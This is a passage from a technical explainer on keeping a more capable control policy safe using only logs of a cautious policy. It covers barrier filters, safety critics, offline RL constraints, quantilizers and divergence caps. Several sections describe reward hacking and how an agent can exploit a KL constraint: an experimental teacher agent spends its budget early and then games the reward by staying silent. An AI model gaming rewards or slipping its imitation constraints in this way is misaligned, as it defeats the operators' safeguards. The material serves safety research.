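The inferred labels were nearly as good as the true ones except on the quadrotor. To save time, the researchers trained the barrier only in the last round of the game. Retraining it in every round reduced the quadrotor's collisions to 9.3%, still six times the rate with true labels. The method also needs the machine's dynamics and the goal-seeking controller, which a log alone doesn't contain.

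### What must hold between the data points

A low training penalty shows only that the barrier condition holds at or near most recorded states. A guarantee has to cover the states in between, and the usual proof limits how fast the relevant functions can change. Let $q(x)$ be the left side of the barrier condition under the control that the filter would apply. Suppose that $q$ changes by at most $L_q$ per unit of distance, and that every state in the region lies within a distance $\rho$ of some checked state $x_i$. Then

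$$q(x)\ge q(x_i)-L_q\,\rho,$$

so the condition holds throughout the region if $q(x_i)\ge L_q\,\rho$ at every checked state. If $q$ can change by 2 per metre and the checked states leave no point more than 0.1 metres away, each of them needs a margin of 0.2. The score must also be sufficiently negative at closely spaced states around the region's edge, or the safe region could leak out between them.

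Tabbara and Sibai note that such proofs assume the data is dense enough that the network never has to generalize and the machine never reaches an unfamiliar state. With 100 values per variable, a grid over two variables has 10,000 points, but a grid over the quadrotor's six state variables has a trillion. The quadrotor's 60 demonstrations contained at most about 18,000 states. Unless the operator fills the gaps with new trials, such a proof can cover only a small region around the old behavior, and the candidate is supposed to leave that region.

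### Positive scores in unfamiliar states

The score is an extrapolation far from the data, and none of the three penalties pushes it below zero there. A cautious policy seldom reaches these states, but a more capable one may do so often. The filter can also lead the machine into unfamiliar states, because every correction makes its path differ from the recorded ones.

Seo and colleagues show how this can happen with a simulated car and two obstacles. The world model's training data had no examples of the car entering one of the obstacles. When the researchers had the model predict a drive into that obstacle, the predicted car jumped out of it to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction would let the car drive into the obstacle.

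Tabbara and Sibai tested an ordinary learned barrier on two simulated robots with speed limits, using five policies trained on recorded data. Filtering actions with the barrier reduced the average violation cost from 0.74 to 0.39 on the Hopper but increased it from 1.49 to 2.34 on the Swimmer. For one Swimmer policy, which imitated all the recorded behavior, the violation cost rose from 2.26 to 5.05, although the result varied widely between trained barriers. Tabbara and Sibai suggest that the Swimmer may have moved further from its data, but they did not test this explanation.

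An experiment on a real robot among pedestrians links failures to unfamiliar situations more directly. In *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025) ran their filter 30 times, and it failed twice (6.7%). Both failures happened when pedestrians moved in ways absent from the training data. The failure rate with unfamiliar movements must be higher than 6.7%, but calculating it requires knowing how many runs included such movements.

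### Filters that also avoid unfamiliar states

Tabbara and Sibai's remedy is a conservative barrier function. From each recorded safe state, they sample random actions $v$, predict the resulting states $x'_v$ with a learned model, and add a penalty that lowers the highest scores among them:

$$\tau\ln\sum_v \exp\big(B(x'_v)/\tau\big).$$

The temperature τ sets how closely this expression follows the highest score. The other penalties keep scores positive for states that the data support. The table reports violations as the average cost for the Swimmer and Hopper, and as the percentage of runs with a collision for navigation from camera images. Performance is the average reward or the percentage of runs that reached the goal.

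| Task | No filter: violations / performance | Ordinary barrier | Conservative barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1.49 / 0.32 | 2.34 / 0.26 | 0.59 / 0.30 |
| Hopper | 0.74 / 0.29 | 0.39 / 0.27 | 0.31 / 0.28 |
| Navigation, imitating all data | 36 / 98 | 6 / 68 | 0 / 86 |
| Navigation, imitating safe data | 22 / 92 | 16 / 78 | 0 / 94 |

The conservative barrier reduced the Swimmer's reward by about 6%, and one navigation policy reached the goal 12 percentage points less often. Even with the barrier, one policy exceeded the cost limit of 1 on both robots, with costs of 1.40 and 1.16. The training data also included unsafe trajectories, which a record of purely cautious behavior would lack.

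Yu and colleagues use familiarity when they label data. Their method marks an uncertain state as safe only if the robot can move from it to a state that is both familiar and positively scored. In the pedestrian experiment, the method succeeded in 28 of 30 runs, compared with 14 for an ordinary learned barrier and 26 for the best standard navigation software. Its paths were 8% longer than that software's but took 9% less time, so the filter did little to reduce performance. However, the robot had learned from 25 minutes of failed driving and only 15 minutes of successful driving, so its training data was not very cautious.

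Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next internal state and treat strong disagreement among them as a failure, so the fallback learns to steer away from unfamiliar states as well as known dangers. They set the disagreement threshold by conformal calibration, which uses held-out data to bound an error rate. The bound limits how often the filter mistakes familiar transitions for unfamiliar ones, but not how often it misses unfamiliar transitions, which is the dangerous error.

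One of their tests used 1,000 cautious trajectories, none of which entered the failure region. With the calibrated threshold, the filter correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. When the researchers raised the threshold by 0.3, it correctly classified only 43% of unsafe states and labeled the rest safe.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Each filter had 1,000 trials.

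| Filter | Failures | Successes | Timeouts | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Trained on successes only | 28% | 71% | 1% | 13.5% |
| Avoids unfamiliar states | 20% | 72% | 8% | 37.7% |
| Avoids unfamiliar and random outcomes | 18% | 54% | 28% | 50.9% |

The filter trained only on successes, the data most like a cautious policy's record, removed about a third of the failures. A filter that also used known failures and a calibrated measure of unfamiliarity removed about half. It intervened much more often and led to more timeouts, but the success rate didn't fall. The last filter also avoided outcomes that were merely random. It prevented only slightly more failures and finished far fewer tasks.

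### When the measure of unfamiliarity fails

Networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a model on 1,500 drives by a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks' disagreement stayed low everywhere, and the car collided when it relied on Seo and colleagues' filter.

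Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with the next camera image. It uses the recent errors to set a radius $r$ and judges the predicted state $\hat z$ by the worst value nearby:

$$\bar V(\hat z)=\min_{\lVert z-\hat z\rVert\le r}V(z).$$

In the slippery zone, the prediction errors grew, the radius widened, and the filter steered the car away in time. This works only if the first errors appear early enough for the car to react. The method's guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the car crashes. The guarantee also assumes that the new drive resembles the drives used for calibration, which isn't true of a newly slippery road.

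Making a filter stricter can cause it to reject safe states, and can even reduce safety. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a world model may compress a safe state and an unsafe one into the same internal state. The filter must then treat them alike, so one that rarely accepts failures will also reject the safe state. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025), the fallback had learned mainly from moments when the ordinary controller was about to enter the unsafe region. A stricter threshold made the fallback take over earlier, in states it hadn't trained on, where it sometimes acted unsafely. Stricter thresholds did not consistently improve safety in the experiments, although each setting had only 50 trials.

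### Allowing for errors in the model

A filter can also require a margin large enough to absorb the model's errors. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require the expected score at the next step to be at least a fraction κ of the current score. Their model predicts the mean μ and covariance Σ of the next state, and their method permits an action only if

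$$\Gamma=B(\mu)-\kappa B(x)-L_B\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}\ \ge 0.$$

$L_B$ limits how fast the score can change, and the last term allows for random disturbances. Suppose the predicted mean is off by at most $\varepsilon_\mu$ and the model understates the spread by at most $\varepsilon_q$. The real machine then satisfies the requirement whenever

$$\Gamma\ge L_B(\varepsilon_\mu+\varepsilon_q).$$

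With κ at 0.95, $L_B$ at 1 and a current score of 0.4, the next score must be at least 0.38 after the allowance for disturbances. If the two errors can be as large as 0.01 and 0.005, the minimum rises to 0.395. *Data-Attributed Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses the same idea to compute an error budget, which is a safe controller's smallest margin divided by the factor by which prediction errors can grow. Both methods require the operator to know how wrong the model could be in the states the candidate will visit, but the cautious log contains evidence of the model's errors only in states the cautious policy visited.

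Kaypak and colleagues tested their barrier method on three simulated robots with two tasks each, and it was safe in every evaluation episode. On two of the circling tasks, at least one other method was equally safe and earned more reward. The barrier method earned about 6% less than the best of these on one task and 13% less on the other. Its training also used a laser sensor to label nearby states as safe or unsafe, which is information that a log of cautious behavior doesn't contain.

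The researchers also calculated an upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe region during one drive. Their general bound stayed close to one, too high to help an operator. A tighter bound for normally distributed disturbances was close to zero over 25 steps, only half a second of driving. Over 40 or 50 steps, it rose whenever the car came near a wall. *Neural Barriers* (2026) reports a similar drawback to guarantees, since adding a guaranteed confidence interval made its controller more conservative.

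### Safety critics

A safety critic is a network that estimates the total future cost of taking an action in a given state. It guides a policy during training and can reject actions, but it may underestimate the cost of actions it has little data on. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) addresses this by training the critic to overestimate the chance of failure.

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, argue that overestimating costs everywhere blurs the difference between safe and dangerous actions, so the policy gets little guidance on how to improve. Their critic concentrates its caution where it is uncertain, using the weight

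$$\tilde u=\log(1+u)\times\big(1+\mathbf 1[Q_C>\bar Q_C]\big).$$

Here $u$ measures the uncertainty about an action, and the weight doubles if the predicted cost $Q_C$ is above the batch average. The method then adjusts the most uncertain estimates toward confident estimates for similar states and actions.

Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer violations, but that figure is relative to an agent with no safety critic. The table gives reward followed by cost for three simulated driving tasks.

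| Task | No critic | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertainty-weighted critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| CarGoal2 | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |

On CarButton1, the agent with the new critic had 37% less cost than the agent without a critic. It had about the same cost as the agent with an ordinary critic, but earned 25% more reward. On CarButton2, it earned three times the reward of the agent with the ordinary critic, but had 56% more cost. An operator with a strict limit on violations might therefore prefer the ordinary critic there, although the results varied a lot between episodes.

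These agents learned by acting, and the critics learned from the costs of the agents' violations. In a record with no violations, every cost is zero, so an ordinary critic could fit the data perfectly by predicting that no action is ever dangerous.

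## Training a more capable policy that stays within the data

A safety filter overrides a risky policy while it runs. An operator can also restrict the policy during training, so that it rarely proposes actions missing from the record. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed record often favors actions that nobody has tried.

### Why ordinary training fails on a fixed record

Many methods learn a value $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. The best-known of them, Q-learning, repeatedly moves each estimate toward a target:

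$$Q(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The reward $r$ and the next state $s'$ come from the record, and γ discounts later rewards. But the maximum covers every possible action $a'$, including actions nobody took in $s'$, whose values the neural network must extrapolate.

Suppose the recorded action is worth 10 and the network estimates its value accurately. Ten untried actions are each worth 8, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The highest of those ten estimates averages about 11.1, and it exceeds the recorded action's estimate in 82% of cases. Although the errors average zero, taking the maximum selects the action the network overrates most. The inflated value then enters the target for the preceding state, and the error spreads to earlier states in the same way.

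A learner that can act corrects such mistakes, because it tries the overrated action, gets less reward than it predicted and lowers its estimate. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) removed that correction by training a standard algorithm on three fixed datasets from the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Each time, the algorithm did much worse than the policy that had collected the data. In one test, two copies of the algorithm learned from identical data, but only one chose the actions that generated it, and the other did worse in every trial.

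More data of the same kind doesn't help. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained a policy for a simulated cheetah on expert data. The policy earned negative rewards while its value estimates were large and positive, and adding samples did not close the gap. Ordinary training often did well on data from a random policy, since random behavior includes every action. A record of cautious behavior covers far fewer actions, so ordinary training is poorly suited to it.

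### How a policy can beat all its demonstrations

A policy can stay within the data and still do better than any trajectory in it. Suppose a delivery robot has logged two trips from the depot to a customer, both through the same junction. On the first trip, it took a quick road to the junction (2 minutes) and a slow road onwards (8 minutes). On the second, it took a slow road to the junction (7 minutes) and a quick road onwards (3 minutes). Imitating either trip would take 10 minutes. A policy that combines the two quick roads takes only 5 minutes, and every action it takes is in the log.

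Q-learning finds this route if it takes the maximum over only the recorded actions. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, from any recorded state, this restricted version does at least as well as the policy that collected the data, provided that actions have predictable results and the record consists of connected trips.

The theorem concerns reward, and a combination of safe parts can be unsafe. Suppose each quick road heats the brakes, and they fail after two in a row. Both logged trips were safe because each used one quick road, but the combined trip uses two and is unsafe. The learner could detect that it had never seen the second quick road taken with hot brakes only if the state at the junction included brake temperature. Lindner and colleagues' convex hull of safe demonstrations would not certify the combined trip if one of its features counted quick roads, since that count is one in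 every demonstration.

### Matching the distribution or staying in the support

A distribution constraint keeps the new policy's action probabilities close to the old ones. A support constraint only forbids actions that the old policy took too rarely:

$$\pi_0(a\mid s)<\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ \pi(a\mid s)=0.$$

Kumar and colleagues argue for the support constraint. If the old policy acted almost at random, matching its distribution means acting at random too, even when the data are good enough to learn something better. They also bound how far the learned policy's value can fall from the best possible, for a set Π of permitted policies:

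$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[C(\Pi)\,\bar\delta+\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,b(\Pi)\Big].$$

$C(\Pi)$ measures how far the permitted policies can stray from the recorded states, $\bar\delta$ is the error of the value updates, and $b(\Pi)$ is the loss from excluding better policies. The formula describes a trade-off, since permitting more policies raises $C$ and lowers $b$. It is of little use as a numerical limit because the factor in front is 9,900 when γ is 0.99.

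The choice between the two constraints matters much more when the record is cautious. The robot's cautious policy drove fast on 1% of trips. With ε at 0.5%, fast driving is in the support, so a policy that satisfies the support constraint may drive fast on every trip. Two of the ten logged fast trips ended in a collision. Support constraints keep value estimates accurate, but they were not designed to keep risk low.

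### Methods that constrain the policy

Fujimoto and colleagues' method, BCQ, trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the data, adjusts each proposal slightly, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. With one proposal and no adjustment, BCQ simply imitates the data, and with many proposals and large adjustments it approaches ordinary Q-learning. It was the only method in their tests that matched or outperformed the policy that produced the data on every task. On one dataset, BCQ did much better than the demonstrator, an expert whose actions were random 30% of the time and noisy otherwise.

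BEAR, from Kumar and colleagues, approximates a support constraint by comparing a few actions sampled from the new policy with a few from the data. Samples this small are little use for estimating how often each action occurs, but they can show that the new policy is taking actions outside the range found in the data. When trained on a million steps from a partly trained policy, BEAR consistently outperformed BCQ, which often did about as well as plain imitation. BEAR did worse on this data when the researchers replaced its test with a distribution constraint.

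Neither result guarantees an improvement on a typical operator's log. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when a single policy had collected all the data, even methods designed to learn from fixed records failed to outperform that policy.

Two later methods change how the learner estimates values. Conservative Q-learning, from 2020, lowers the estimates for actions the learner rates highly and raises them for recorded actions. Tabbara and Sibai's conservative barrier function uses the same idea. Implicit Q-learning, from 2021, never evaluates an unrecorded action during value training. It estimates how well the better recorded actions turned out, then gives those actions more weight when it imitates the data.

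Research since then has made the support constraint more exact. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a network to estimate how common each action was in the data and penalizes uncommon ones. Its argument is that limiting the divergence between two policies is a poor way to keep one inside the other's support. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a fixed penalty outside the support and none inside, so the policy can choose freely among supported actions. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) brings several kinds of constraint into one framework. It describes an earlier method whose policy depends only on how good each supported action looks:

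$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto e^{A(s,a)/\tau}\quad\text{if }\pi_0(a\mid s)>0,\ \text{and zero otherwise.}$$

$A$ is the action's advantage over the policy's average, and τ sets how strongly the policy prefers better actions. The formula doesn't depend on how likely the old policy was to take an action, as long as that probability was above zero. This works well when the data come from a mediocre policy, whose habits aren't worth keeping. But in a cautious policy, the low probability of fast driving was itself a safety measure, which the new policy loses.

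An operator can restore some protection with an explicit cost limit, as in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*. Such a method generally needs a safety critic to estimate future costs, and the learner will favor actions whose cost the critic underestimates. A cost limit therefore works best with a constraint that keeps the policy to situations and actions with enough recorded cases to estimate costs.

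### SPIBB

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* presents SPIBB, a method that keeps the old policy's behavior where data are scarce. SPIBB uses a threshold $N$ to separate rare combinations of state and action from common ones, and in each state it chooses the best action among the common ones. With high probability, the new policy is worse than the old one by at most a known margin. The threshold has to be large enough to ensure safety but small enough to leave room for improvement.

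The robot's log has 900 slow trips, 90 medium and 10 fast, and the reward is deliveries per hour.

| Threshold $N$ | What SPIBB does | Estimated collision rate | Average of the hourly delivery figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Keeps the old policy | 1.4% | 10.4 |
| 50 | Fast on 1% of trips, medium on 99% | 3.5% | 14.0 |
| 10 | Fast on every trip | 20% | 18.0 |

With a threshold of 10, as in the experiments in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), ten fast trips are just enough to count as common. SPIBB met its guarantee in every row, since "safe" here means that the reward doesn't fall. To make SPIBB avoid collisions, the operator would have to subtract a penalty for them from the reward or set a separate limit on them. A variant can also lower the probability of a rare action that looks bad, but it never raises the probability of a rare action.

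### Capping every likelihood ratio

A cap on the likelihood ratio limits risk directly, without any estimate of which actions are dangerous. Suppose that no action becomes more than $k$ times likelier in any situation, so $\pi_1(a\mid x)\le k\,\pi_0(a\mid x)$, and that losses are never negative. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\sum_a\pi_1(a\mid x)\,\ell(x,a)\ \le\ k\,\mathbb{E}_x\sum_a\pi_0(a\mid x)\,\ell(x,a).$$

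The left side is the new policy's risk, and the right side is $k$ times the old policy's risk. With $k=4$ and the robot's logged risk of 1.4%, the new risk is at most 5.6%.

The original candidate far exceeds this cap because it drives fast 30 times as often as the cautious policy. The upper bound on its risk is 30 × 1.4%, or 42%, although the risk estimated from the log is about 7.9%. The bound is loose because it covers the case where every violation came from fast trips.

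An operator who knows nothing about the constraint needs the cap on every action to have the same guarantee. If one action became more than $k$ times as likely, and only that action caused harm, the risk would rise by more than a factor of $k$.

The bound also assumes that the cautious policy's true risk is 1.4%. With 14 violations in 1,000 trips, the true rate could be as high as about 2.2% at 95% confidence, which would raise the bound to nearly 9%. The situations must also stay the same, because a cap on speeds doesn't limit the risk on new routes.

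A cap on single actions gives much weaker protection when harm depends on a sequence. Suppose the brakes fail after three fast trips in a row, and under the cautious policy the chance that any given three trips are all fast is one in a million. If the new policy may make each trip fast four times as often, that chance can rise by a factor of 4³, or 64. To keep the factor at 4, the operator has to cap the probability of whole sequences.

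### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a policy of this kind in *Quantilizers* (2016). A $q$-quantilizer ranks a trusted policy's possible actions by expected utility, then samples from the top fraction $q$ in proportion to the trusted policy's probabilities. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of the trusted policy, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times, according to MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015).

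For the robot, a cap of 4 corresponds to a 0.25-quantilizer. It starts with the fastest trips and multiplies their share by four, from 1% to 4%. Medium trips go from 9% to 36%, and slow trips make up the remaining 60%. The average delivery figure rises from 10.4 to about 11.8, a third of the gain the original candidate offers. The estimated collision rate is 2.6%, well below the guaranteed maximum of 5.6%. No policy under the same cap can deliver more, because the quantilizer already gives the best actions the highest probability allowed.

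*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is probably fine even if nobody has inspected the apples. The paper also asks how to choose an acceptable level of risk. An operator who has measured the old policy's risk can divide the risk tolerance α by it to get the largest permitted $k$. Prinster and colleagues calibrate a similar cap on data instead of relying on this worst-case calculation.

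*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from the real goal. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, while the real goal was to stay up and move ahead. Agents trained to maximize the stated reward scored high on it but did badly on the real goal. The quantilizers did better than those agents on all three tasks.

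The quantilizers were less impressive when compared with plain imitation. The 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that his quantilizers were neural networks imitating a sample of the best demonstrations, which only approximates the policy in the theorem. For instance, the top 1% of the 3,835 hopping demonstrations is about 38.

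The theory's guarantee assumes that whatever the stated reward leaves out can be arbitrarily bad but only moderately good. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly both in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility.

### Why an average penalty is weaker

Most methods that keep a policy near another one penalize the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)},$$

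which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio under the new policy. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Because it is an average, a huge ratio on a rare action can cost very little. The table compares the robot's quantilizer with a policy that takes some one-in-a-million action on 1% of trips and otherwise behaves as before. The last column gives the chi-squared divergence, the average ratio under the new policy minus one.

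| Policy | Largest ratio | KL, in nats | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25-quantilizer | 4 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| One-in-a-million action raised to 1% | 10,000 | 0.08 | 100 |

The second policy is closer to the cautious policy in KL divergence than the first is. But if the rare action is catastrophic, the second policy has made it 10,000 times more likely.

The measures also guarantee different limits on the collision rate. A KL of 0.31 nats from the cautious policy guarantees, on its own, only that the rate is at most about 18%. For a chi-squared divergence of 1.0, an inequality in Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, gives a limit of about 13%. The ratio cap gives a limit of 5.6%.

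Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how an optimizer could exploit the weakness of KL. Suppose the reward function mistakenly gives a reward of 10,000 to a behavior that the old policy produces once in 100 million tries. A new policy that produces it once in 1,000 tries raises the average reward by 10 with a KL of only about 0.01 nats, but is no better at its real task. Kwa and colleagues proved that when extreme rewards are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), a policy can reach any average reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. The two language-model reward functions they examined seemed to have lighter tails, for which KL does limit the average reward.

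*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends replacing KL with chi-squared divergence, which penalizes a large log-ratio exponentially instead of linearly. It also recommends comparing the states that the new and original policies visit, since small changes in action can add up. In the paper's insulin simulation, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the original at each step, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

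Their results support the second change, penalizing differences in visited states as well as actions, more strongly. In the insulin task, the original policy's true reward was −72.6 thousand, and a policy trained with a KL penalty on actions alone scored −73.4 thousand. Applying the KL penalty to visited states and actions raised the reward to −48.9 thousand, and replacing KL with chi-squared raised it slightly further, to −47.6 thousand. Chi-squared made more difference in a small grid world, where it raised the reward from 6.86 to 9.17. In a pandemic simulation, the best penalty was KL on visited states. All of these agents trained by interacting with a simulator. An operator with only a log would have to estimate which states the new policy will visit.

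### When the trusted policy is itself a model

The robot's software contains the cautious policy's exact probabilities. If the cautious policy is a person, the operator has to train an imitator on the record of that person's behavior and penalize the candidate for departing from the imitator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such a penalty may not restrain a capable agent.

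Part of the problem is that the candidate and the person can both be close in KL to the imitator without the candidate being close to the person. Suppose the person never takes a certain action, while the imitator and the candidate both take it 1% of the time. The candidate's KL from the imitator is zero, and the person's KL from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. But the candidate's KL from the person is infinite, because the candidate sometimes takes an action that the person never takes.

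The imitator has a reason to leave such possibilities open. In a new situation, a careful imitator can't be sure what the person would do, so it gives some probability to many actions, including ones the person would reject. Cohen and colleagues make this precise with an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the record and gives shorter programs more weight:

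1. Take any program that predicts the person well, and pick an event $E$ that has never happened.
2. Add a few lines so that after $E$ the program pursues the agent's reward instead of imitating the person. The additions cost some number of bits, Δ.
3. The record can't distinguish the two programs, since $E$ has never happened. The altered program therefore keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original.
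4. When $E$ happens, the agent can switch entirely to pursuing its reward. The total KL cost is at most about Δ bits, however long it continues.

Δ is small if the event and the reward are simple to describe. Δ does not depend on how much data the imitator had, except that simple unprecedented events become scarcer as the data grows. Cohen and colleagues proved that they become scarcer extremely slowly.

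They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model, as the imitator. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. Its KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation could not exceed a fixed budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and gave a steady reward of 0.5. The first few silences used much of the budget, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. A judge model preferred Mixtral's own teaching to the agent's 89% of the time with the 20-nat budget and 85% with a 10-nat budget.

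A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. They acknowledge that their model and training were too weak to confirm the theory directly. The theorem relies on reward-seeking behavior being simple, but silence was simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. The experiment does show that an agent can use up a KL budget early and then depart from the imitated behavior for the rest of an episode, so a low average KL per word gives little assurance that the agent is still imitating.

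A ratio cap would limit unlikely behavior more tightly than a KL budget. Suppose the imitator has a one-in-a-million chance of following a course of behavior that the person would never follow. If the cap lets the policy make any whole course of behavior at most four times as likely as it is under the imitator, the policy's chance of following this one is at most four in a million. A KL budget of 1.39 nats, the most that any policy under that cap can use, would allow about 13%. But because the cap is relative to the imitator, it can't reduce the chance to zero, and it would also restrict any useful behavior that the imitator is unlikely to produce.

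Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of models that remain plausible given the record, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. If the set contains the true model of the person, the imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to do something. A KL budget or ratio cap relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person.

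The requests for help become rare over time, but nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator for realistic models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several networks trained together might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this when a catastrophe is possible. The networks might all miss the same possibility, as the networks in Cao and Bansal's slippery-road test did.

### Tried is not the same as safe

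If an action is in the support of a cautious policy, the policy sometimes took it. The action may still have been unsafe, because even an accepted policy can make mistakes, and a new policy may repeat those mistakes more often.

Wachi and colleagues studied an extreme case, in which a system draws $N$ outputs from a trusted model, discards those that a learned safety check rejects, and returns the one with the highest learned reward. The trusted model could have produced every output the system returns, and no output becomes more than $N$ times as likely, as long as the system returns nothing when the check rejects all the draws. Suppose that 1% of the model's outputs are unsafe, pass the check, and score higher than any safe output. The system then returns an unsafe output about 63% of the time with 100 draws and 99% of the time with 500. Limiting divergence from the filtered model restricts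 this amplification but doesn't remove the unsafe outputs that pass the check. A policy that copies the filtered model exactly will still produce them as often as that model does.

So an operator needs to check the logged outcomes of each action that the new policy would make more likely, and how many of those outcomes there are. Even if all ten fast trips had ended without a collision, the true collision rate at high speed could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

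## Estimating a new policy's risk from the old policy's data

Restricting the candidate policy during training doesn't show how often it would break the rules. The usual way to estimate this without running the candidate is importance weighting, which multiplies each loss logged under the old policy by the ratio of the candidate's likelihood of producing the logged behavior to the old policy's.

### Reweighting the log

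In a situation $x$, the candidate's risk is the sum of each action's loss times the candidate's probability of taking that action. Multiplying and dividing every term by $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ leaves the sum unchanged:

$$\sum_a \pi_1(a\mid x)\,\ell(x,a)=\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_1(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,\ell(x,a).$$

The right side is an average over the cautious policy's actions, and the log is a sample of those actions. We can therefore estimate the candidate's risk by multiplying each logged loss by its trip's ratio $w_i$ and averaging the results.

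| Speed | Likelihood ratio | Violations | Weighted violations | Share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.22 | 9 | 2.0 | 3% |
| Medium | 5.56 | 3 | 16.7 | 21% |
| Fast | 30 | 2 | 60.0 | 76% |

The weighted violations add up to 78.7 over 1,000 trips, so the estimated risk is 7.9%, more than five times the cautious policy's. Three-quarters of that figure comes from two collisions in the ten fast trips. One more fast-trip collision would raise the estimate to 10.9%, and one fewer would lower it to 4.9%. The 95% confidence interval for the collision rate on fast trips is 2.5% to 56%. That range puts the candidate's risk between about 3% and 19%, even if the logged rates for slow and medium trips are exactly right.

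Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use a common rule of thumb for how much information remains after weighting, called the effective sample size:

$$\hat n=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For the robot this is 1,000² / 11,822, or about 85 trips out of 1,000. Even 85 is too high, because the formula uses only the weights, and the robot's collisions are most common on the trips with the largest weights. Judging by the spread of the weighted losses, the estimate is about as precise as one from 38 trips the candidate drove itself.

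In the earlier example where the robot had never driven fast, reweighting the losses gave an estimated risk of 1.9%, the lowest that the log allowed. Thomas and colleagues note the same kind of underestimate in their own work, but they were estimating reward, so the error makes a new policy look worse than it is. An operator estimating risk can also make the error fall on the cautious side by scoring each trip one if it had no violation and zero if it did, then reweighting the scores. For that log, this gives a violation-free rate of 68.1% and therefore an estimated risk of 31.9%, the highest that the log allows.

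### Long tasks

When a task has many steps, the weight of a whole run is the product of the ratios at each step:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_1(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Multiplied over 50 steps, a ratio of 1.1 per step gives a weight of about 117, while a ratio of 0.9 gives about 0.005. Two runs whose ratios differ only slightly at each step can therefore differ in weight by a factor of about 23,000.

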